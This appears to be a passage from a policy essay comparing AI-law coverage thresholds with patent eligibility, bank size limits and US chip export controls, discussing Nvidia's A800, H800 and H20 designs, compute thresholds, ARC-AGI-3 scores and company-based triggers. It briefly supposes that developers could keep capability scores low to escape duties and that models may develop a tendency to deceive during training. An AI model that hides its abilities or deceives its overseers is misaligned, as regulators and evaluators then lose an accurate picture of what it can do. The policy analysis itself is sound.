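The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. The second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once.

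The table calculates performance from each chip's rated speed. Density is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Chip | Performance | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 limit: 4,800 and 600 GB/s | 2023 limit: 4,800, or 1,600 with density 5.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
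| H800 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering the A800 in China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The server maker Lenovo's documentation site, Lenovo Press, lists link speed as the only difference between the A800 and the A100. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. Patent attorneys had no test that clear, so they could never be sure a redrafted claim would pass.

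The A800 resembled a reworded patent claim, because Nvidia kept the chip's calculating speed and lowered only the quantity that would have brought it under the rule. Nvidia adapted the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Fortune (2023) reported that the controls had threatened to cost Nvidia hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A typical bank would save far less by staying under $10 billion in assets.

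BIS rewrote the limits a year later. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS's explanation that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI". BIS dropped the link speed criterion and restricted any data-centre chip with a performance of at least 4,800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks officials also worried that Chinese companies would train models on larger numbers of weaker chips. Cutting the performance limit to 1,600 for all chips would also have restricted old chips and gaming chips, so BIS applied the lower figure only to dense chips, which are usually newer.

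The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the density limit as "designed to preempt future workarounds". The new rules also created a band just below the limit, where a seller must notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days while it decides whether to require a licence. One part of the band starts at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, and the other at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

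Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 on performance and 2.9 on density. It fell 1.3% below the performance threshold in the first part of the band and about 9% below the density threshold in the second. Its links ran at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100's, because the rule no longer counted link speed.

The revised limits did reduce the chips' calculating speed. The A800 had given up none, whereas the H20 had only about 15% of the H100's. But the limits did not cover memory speed, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers users, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 too, and a few months later it started granting them.

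The notification band would be useful in AI law. The three state laws impose no duties on developers below 10^26 operations, so those states will not collect the compute totals they would need to detect bunching just under the threshold. Requiring developers to report any run above half the threshold would provide those totals.

The 2023 rules also depend on how words are interpreted, despite their numerical thresholds. Non-data-centre chips face lighter rules, so BIS has to decide whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. CSET says BIS and companies' lawyers will consider a chip's features and advertising. The US definitions of a foundation model refer to what a developer designed the model to do, so they could lead to similar arguments.

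The government can also change a limit's effect without changing the number. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, under strict conditions. The H200's performance is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit.

### Renting the chips instead

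The 2022 rule restricted chips by destination, so a Chinese company could still use them in a data centre abroad. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of this gap by requiring licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that these companies could otherwise set up servers in other countries and keep training models there. CSET pointed out at the time that they could still rent chips from American and other foreign cloud providers.

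Rented remote access gives China computing power equal to about a million H100s in 2026 and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to an October 2026 *South China Morning Post* report cited by ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that by early November Nvidia had begun to limit such rentals, with a 51% non-Chinese quota for its partners.

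A new chip export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of total performance to companies headquartered in China or another listed country. Data centres that already exceed that limit have 90 days to get a licence.

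Twelve million points is about 760 H100s. At 35% utilisation, these would take nearly five months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek's V3. The limit is low enough to obstruct serious training in one place. However, a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers. It would struggle to train one large model across all of them, but could use them for experiments, synthetic data or answering users' queries.

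The rule counts "linked" data centres, which share work and data, as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule would combine them, and to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers. The total now depends on what counts as one unit, as it does when companies split a training run.

The same rule repealed a January 2025 export control that the government had never enforced. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

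BIS took a year to respond to the A800 and three years to limit rentals after CSET described the gap. That is slow compared with companies that release new models every few months, but much faster than Congress has been with bank size thresholds or Section 101. BIS can change its figures by regulation, without an act of Congress.

### Do developers want less compute anyway?

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter post on AI policy, argues that compute thresholds have a weakness that bank size thresholds lack. Companies generally want to grow, so staying under a size limit means giving up something they value. Compute is a cost that developers would like to cut even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. The post's example is a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one eighteenth as many parameters.

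The post acknowledges that frontier developers aim for massive scale, and the largest known training runs have since grown far beyond the original GPT-4's. A developer that learns to train more efficiently can use the savings to build a better model for the same money. Leading companies have mostly done this because they compete on ability, although even a leader sometimes trains with less compute, as with GPT-5. Companies content to match last year's best model are more likely to keep the savings, so their models are the most likely to fall below a threshold.

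The contrast with banks also matters less near the threshold. A bank grows until another loan is barely worth making, and a developer trains until more compute is barely worth buying, so either can cut back slightly and lose almost nothing. They differ more over time, because economic growth pushes more banks over a fixed threshold, while better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute and stay below it.

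## Where the comparison with patents holds and where it fails

There appears to be no published forecast, based on software patents, of how definitions of frontier AI will fare. Work that covers both subjects, such as Just Security's *Changing the Story*, is about whether inventors can patent AI. The closest comparison is *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024), which covers older US definitions of supercomputers, new chemicals and small electric motors. Any inference from patents to AI law depends on whether the causes that moved the boundary of patent eligibility also operate in AI law, and some of them plainly don't.

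### Applicants want in, developers want out

Patent applicants want to fall inside a legal line and AI developers have reasons to stay outside one, but both have reasons to arrange their affairs around it, so the forecast of avoidance still holds. The difference matters more for who has to act. Someone who wants a patent must apply and gets nothing until an examiner agrees, but a developer that believes its model is below California's threshold doesn't ask anyone, so avoidance is harder to detect in AI law.

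The stakes are lower in AI law. An inventor whose invention is ineligible loses the whole patent, whereas a covered developer in California only has to publish some documents and report incidents. Unless a law makes developers wait for a licence, they will probably put much less effort into avoiding coverage than patent attorneys put into avoiding ineligibility.

Patent law also had money on both sides. Patent owners argued for broad eligibility and the companies they sued argued for narrow eligibility, which is one reason eligibility both expanded and contracted between 1998 and 2019. In AI law, the companies with the most to spend mostly want narrower duties. Their opponents are largely advocacy groups, which have less money and no lawsuit of their own in which to argue. Covered developers have some reason to want their rivals covered too, but the bills that lost their broader clauses before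 becoming law suggest that this does little to offset the pressure for narrower duties.

### Many applications, few models

Because there are only a few dozen models to classify, a small team of AI regulators can examine each one carefully, so their decisions should mostly avoid the large differences seen between patent examiners.

A vague phrase gets its meaning from decided cases, and AI law will produce few. Lemley and Zyontz counted 808 rulings on patent eligibility in five years, and lawyers still can't define an abstract idea. At two court disputes a year, an AI law would need about 400 years to produce as many. AI developers will also learn what the law covers more slowly than patent applicants did. A rejected applicant gets reasons and can try again for the price of an attorney's time, while a laboratory makes a few large training runs a year and may get no official response to any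 of them.

Developers also replace their leading models within a year or so, while a patent lasts about 20 years from filing. Alice's first patent, granted under the State Street test, was therefore still in force in 2014, when it failed the new test. A new reading of an AI definition will rarely affect a model that its developer classified under the old one, so drift is much less harmful to developers than it was to patent owners.

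### Who can challenge a wrong answer

A company sued for infringement has a strong reason to challenge the patent, and the law lets it. But if a developer wrongly treats a model as uncovered, it is hard to see who could challenge that decision. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury of its own. Someone who thinks a company should have published a safety framework will rarely have it. Under the three state laws, a court will probably consider whether a model is covered only if the state brings a case.

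The EU has a partial substitute. Bullock and colleagues note that the Commission can classify a model after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, so at least one group outside the Commission can raise the question.

Court challenges corrected perhaps one in several hundred patents, but these were disproportionately the valuable ones, because it is rarely worth paying lawyers to challenge a patent that threatens no one. AI law has no similar way to direct scrutiny to the models that matter most, so in this respect the patent record probably makes AI law look safer than it is.

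### Judges' words and regulators' numbers

The comparison with patents fails most clearly on how the rules can change, and the difference favours AI law. The three exceptions to patent eligibility come from the Supreme Court and appear nowhere in Section 101, so judges could neglect or revive them without any vote. *Against the Abstract-Ideas Exclusion* (Shahshahani, 2025) describes how four recent Supreme Court cases revived the doctrine of patentable subject matter after the Federal Circuit "had left it for dead". Judges can't do the same to a number. The figure of 10^26 is the same quantity it was in 2023, and an official who wants a different one has to change it openly.

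The advantage is smaller if nobody can change the number quickly. California, New York and Illinois would each need to pass a new statute to change theirs. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figures starting in 2027, but SB 53 doesn't give any agency that power.

A US federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them, and wait 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. Bullock and colleagues estimate that reaching a final rule takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold during a two-year rulemaking, so a new compute threshold could be badly out of date when it takes effect. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Bureau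 of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for its rule on chip sales to China.

For decades, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), and an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judge or if Congress has delegated the question.

Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a judge would more likely compare the two definitions and choose the better reading. An agency that defined "frontier model" without clear authority would be in much the same position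 as the patent office, whose guidance the Federal Circuit is free to ignore.

Congress can prevent this by expressly delegating the definition to an agency, but it would have to word the delegation carefully, because a power to reset the compute figure might not let the agency use a measure other than training compute.

In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the Clinton administration repeatedly raised the threshold to avoid hurting American manufacturers. This worked for a while, but eventually the unit itself stopped being a useful measure, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to Bullock and colleagues. This is a better precedent for the numerical part of an AI definition than anything in patent law. Training compute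 could also stop being a useful measure if developers keep shifting their spending to the computation that models use when they answer.

### What a number saves

Legal theorists call a command like "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" a rule, and one like "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that the main difference is when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle a rule's content before anyone acts, while a judge or official settles a standard's content afterwards. A rule usually costs more to write than a standard but less to interpret and apply.

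A precise rule pays for itself if officials apply it often enough. Suppose a compute threshold costs $2 million to set and $10,000 to apply to each model, while a phrase such as "broadly capable" costs $500,000 to draft and $500,000 in lawyers and experts to apply to each model. The threshold is cheaper in total from the fourth model onwards. Even if updating it cost $2 million every year, it would still be cheaper in any year with five or more models.

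With 30 models a year, applying a numerical threshold would cost $2.3 million, and applying a phrase that requires judgement would cost $15 million. The difference is small compared with the cost of one large training run, so an AI regulator could afford to use judgement if that produced better answers. The patent office handles far more cases, and spending an extra $1,000 on each of 300,000 applications would cost $300 million a year.

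Patent law applies a standard to an enormous number of cases, while AI law applies a rule to very few, and each seems to have chosen the form that would suit the other. In its 2019 guidance, the patent office in effect tried to make the standard more like a rule by including a short list of abstract ideas, and examiners did become more consistent.

Kaplow also provides the best argument for a numerical threshold in AI law, which is that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training wants to know its legal position before it starts, and a compute threshold makes that possible. But a developer that knows the threshold can also avoid regulation by staying just below it.

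### The case for compute thresholds

A law that relies on compute alone, as the three state laws largely do to identify frontier models, resists the kind of redescription that patent attorneys practised. It still collects verbal questions over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several:

- Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy. Does the repeated work count twice?
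- If models come to learn continuously while people use them, is all of that use "training"?
- If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, does a small model built to that design inherit its status?

They think lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but that states might answer them differently and developers could exploit the choices to stay just under a threshold.

Bullock and colleagues add that compute is a proxy for a proxy of risk, and that a definition built on such a measure tends to stop serving its purpose, particularly once companies start to treat the measure as a target.

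The best defence of compute thresholds, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, accepts most of this. It appeared in late 2024, soon after California's governor had questioned the purpose of thresholds, and argues that a threshold should decide only which models to test. The tests would look for abilities that no model has yet but the next generation might, such as giving an amateur substantial help in building a biological weapon. These abilities are most likely to appear first in models trained with more compute than any before. Regulators would test every model above the threshold and restrict only those that failed. If a whole generation proved harmless, they would raise the threshold.

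Transformer also considers alternatives to filtering models by compute. Without any filter, every new model would need costly safety tests, which large companies could afford but many start-ups couldn't. Most of those tests would be unnecessary, since nearly all the models would predictably be harmless. The number of users and the money spent track a model's ability less closely than compute does.

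It also answers the technical objections. Hiding a training run is unlikely, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. If reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 need less training compute, lawmakers can also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or add a clause covering any model of similar ability. The article calls that clause "a bit of a fudge", but argues that a fast-moving industry sometimes needs one.

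The most common criticism of thresholds, that compute is a poor measure of danger, does not defeat this defence, because the filter's only job is to choose models for testing. The patent record also supports the design. The European Patent Office lets almost everything past its first hurdle and does the real filtering afterwards, and it kept refusing pure business methods even after its theory changed completely. Companies also have less reason to stay below a line when the only consequence of crossing it is a test.

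The argument has also weakened since 2024. It relied on the best language models always having been those trained with the most compute, a pattern that GPT-5 very probably broke by using less than GPT-4.5. The reply about secret training addresses only lying, but a developer can lawfully lower its compute total by choosing a favourable way to count. Transformer deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should eventually fall as algorithms improve and smaller models become dangerous.

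The greatest weakness is that testing can clear a harmless model that the filter caught, but a dangerous model that the filter missed is never tested. The similar-ability clause was supposed to cover those missed models. SB 1047 had such a clause, but California's legislators removed it.

### Definitions by capability

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's AI testing centre write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. This would deal with the ageing problem directly, because a definition based on capabilities applies however little compute a developer needed.

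A capability-based definition worded in general terms is the closest thing in AI law to patent law's "abstract idea". The 2023 executive order, for example, referred to models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Two experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether it fits that phrase, and with a few disputes a year, the courts would take a very long time to settle what it means.

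Tying the definition to a test score would not easily solve the problem, as ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows. When ARC Prize (2026), which runs the test, launched it in March, humans scored 100% and the best AI systems 0.26%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a new OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, tested in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations.

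| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If a law passed in March had regulated any model scoring above 60%, it would have covered no models at first. In September, it would have covered this model under five of the eight measurements but not the other three. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize also revised five metrics after launch.

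By November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% in an adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The test went from almost impossible to solved in eight months. Lawmakers can eventually raise a compute threshold tenfold, but they can't set a pass mark above 100%, so they would have to find a new test and argue about it from the beginning.

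A model's score depends on how the test is set up, which is an even bigger problem for a legal definition. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that an earlier model scored badly because the official setup discarded its reasoning. OpenAI wanted a high score, so it found and published the settings that produced one. A developer whose legal duties began at a certain score would have an incentive to keep its score low, and outside testers might never discover what the model could do.

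Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that any law triggered by dangerous abilities would reward companies for not looking for them, and for now the public relies on those same companies to find out what their models can do. Patent attorneys have learned to play down what an invention is for when that helps them reach a lenient examiner.

A test of a specific danger might age better than ARC-AGI-3, which measures general problem-solving. A test of whether a model gives an amateur real help in making a pathogen could keep the same pass mark even when many models pass, because all of them would be dangerous. Ageing is mainly a problem for definitions meant to single out the few most advanced models. The results of a danger test would still depend on how the test is set up, and they could come too late if, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect, some of the worst properties, such as a tendency to deceive,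 emerge during training.

Bullock and colleagues describe another approach, in which the law covers models that regulators don't yet understand, and a model leaves the frontier category once officials know enough about it. US chemicals law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and anything not on it counts as new and needs permission. The approach resembles patent law's novelty test more than its eligibility test, because an official compares the new thing with a record of old ones. But deciding when a model is familiar enough would take much more judgement than chemists need to tell whether two substances are the same.

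### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law classify developers. In their example, it would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. Ball also wrote the Hyperdimensional post against compute thresholds and joined the White House science office after co-writing this paper.

They compare drugs with banks. A drug that has left the factory doesn't become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators watch the whole bank. They argue that an AI developer is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models and the systems around them. Some of the risks don't come from any particular model, such as a foreign government stealing an important training method or an employee sabotaging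 a safety system.

Much of the patent record is argument over how to describe the thing being classified, and regulating companies rather than models avoids much of this. Under a model-based law, someone has to decide when a fine-tuned, merged or enlarged model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a covered company to regularly disclose any major new abilities it had found in any of its models. The company could draw the boundaries between its models however it liked, because no legal duty would depend on them.

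A spending test is also hard for the leading companies to avoid. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months of 2026. Cutting that by a tenth would still leave the company far above $1 billion a year.

The sample definition also contains a vague phrase, since it counts only research aimed at models that can reason at a level "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company could say its research had a narrower aim, much as a software patent applicant can say that an invention is about databases. The paper offers the wording only as an illustration, but any spending test needs a rule for which spending counts.

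Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company-based trigger to need updating much less often than a compute threshold, because leading companies change more slowly than models do. The leading companies may well stay the same, but their budgets are changing quickly. Anthropic's was growing about fourfold a year, close to the growth rate of the largest training runs. At that pace, a company spending $100 million a year would pass $1 billion in about 20 months.

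A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US courts and regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements in company law, bankruptcy, employment and banking, and that with so few developers at the frontier, any attempt would be obvious. Their reply is mostly convincing, but drafters can still get this wrong. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate leaves out a directly owned subsidiary.

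They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below any spending threshold, and concede they have no very good answer to it. Distillation makes this a pressing problem.

They also mention, as a possible intermediate step, a hybrid in which a company that has trained even one model with 10^26 operations comes under rules that apply to everything it does. Judging by the evidence from patents and banks, this would be harder to avoid than a threshold for individual models, an advantage they don't discuss. A developer can get under a model threshold by cutting a single training run by a tenth, and lose very little. It would have to keep every run below the threshold for as long as the law lasted to stay outside a company-wide rule.
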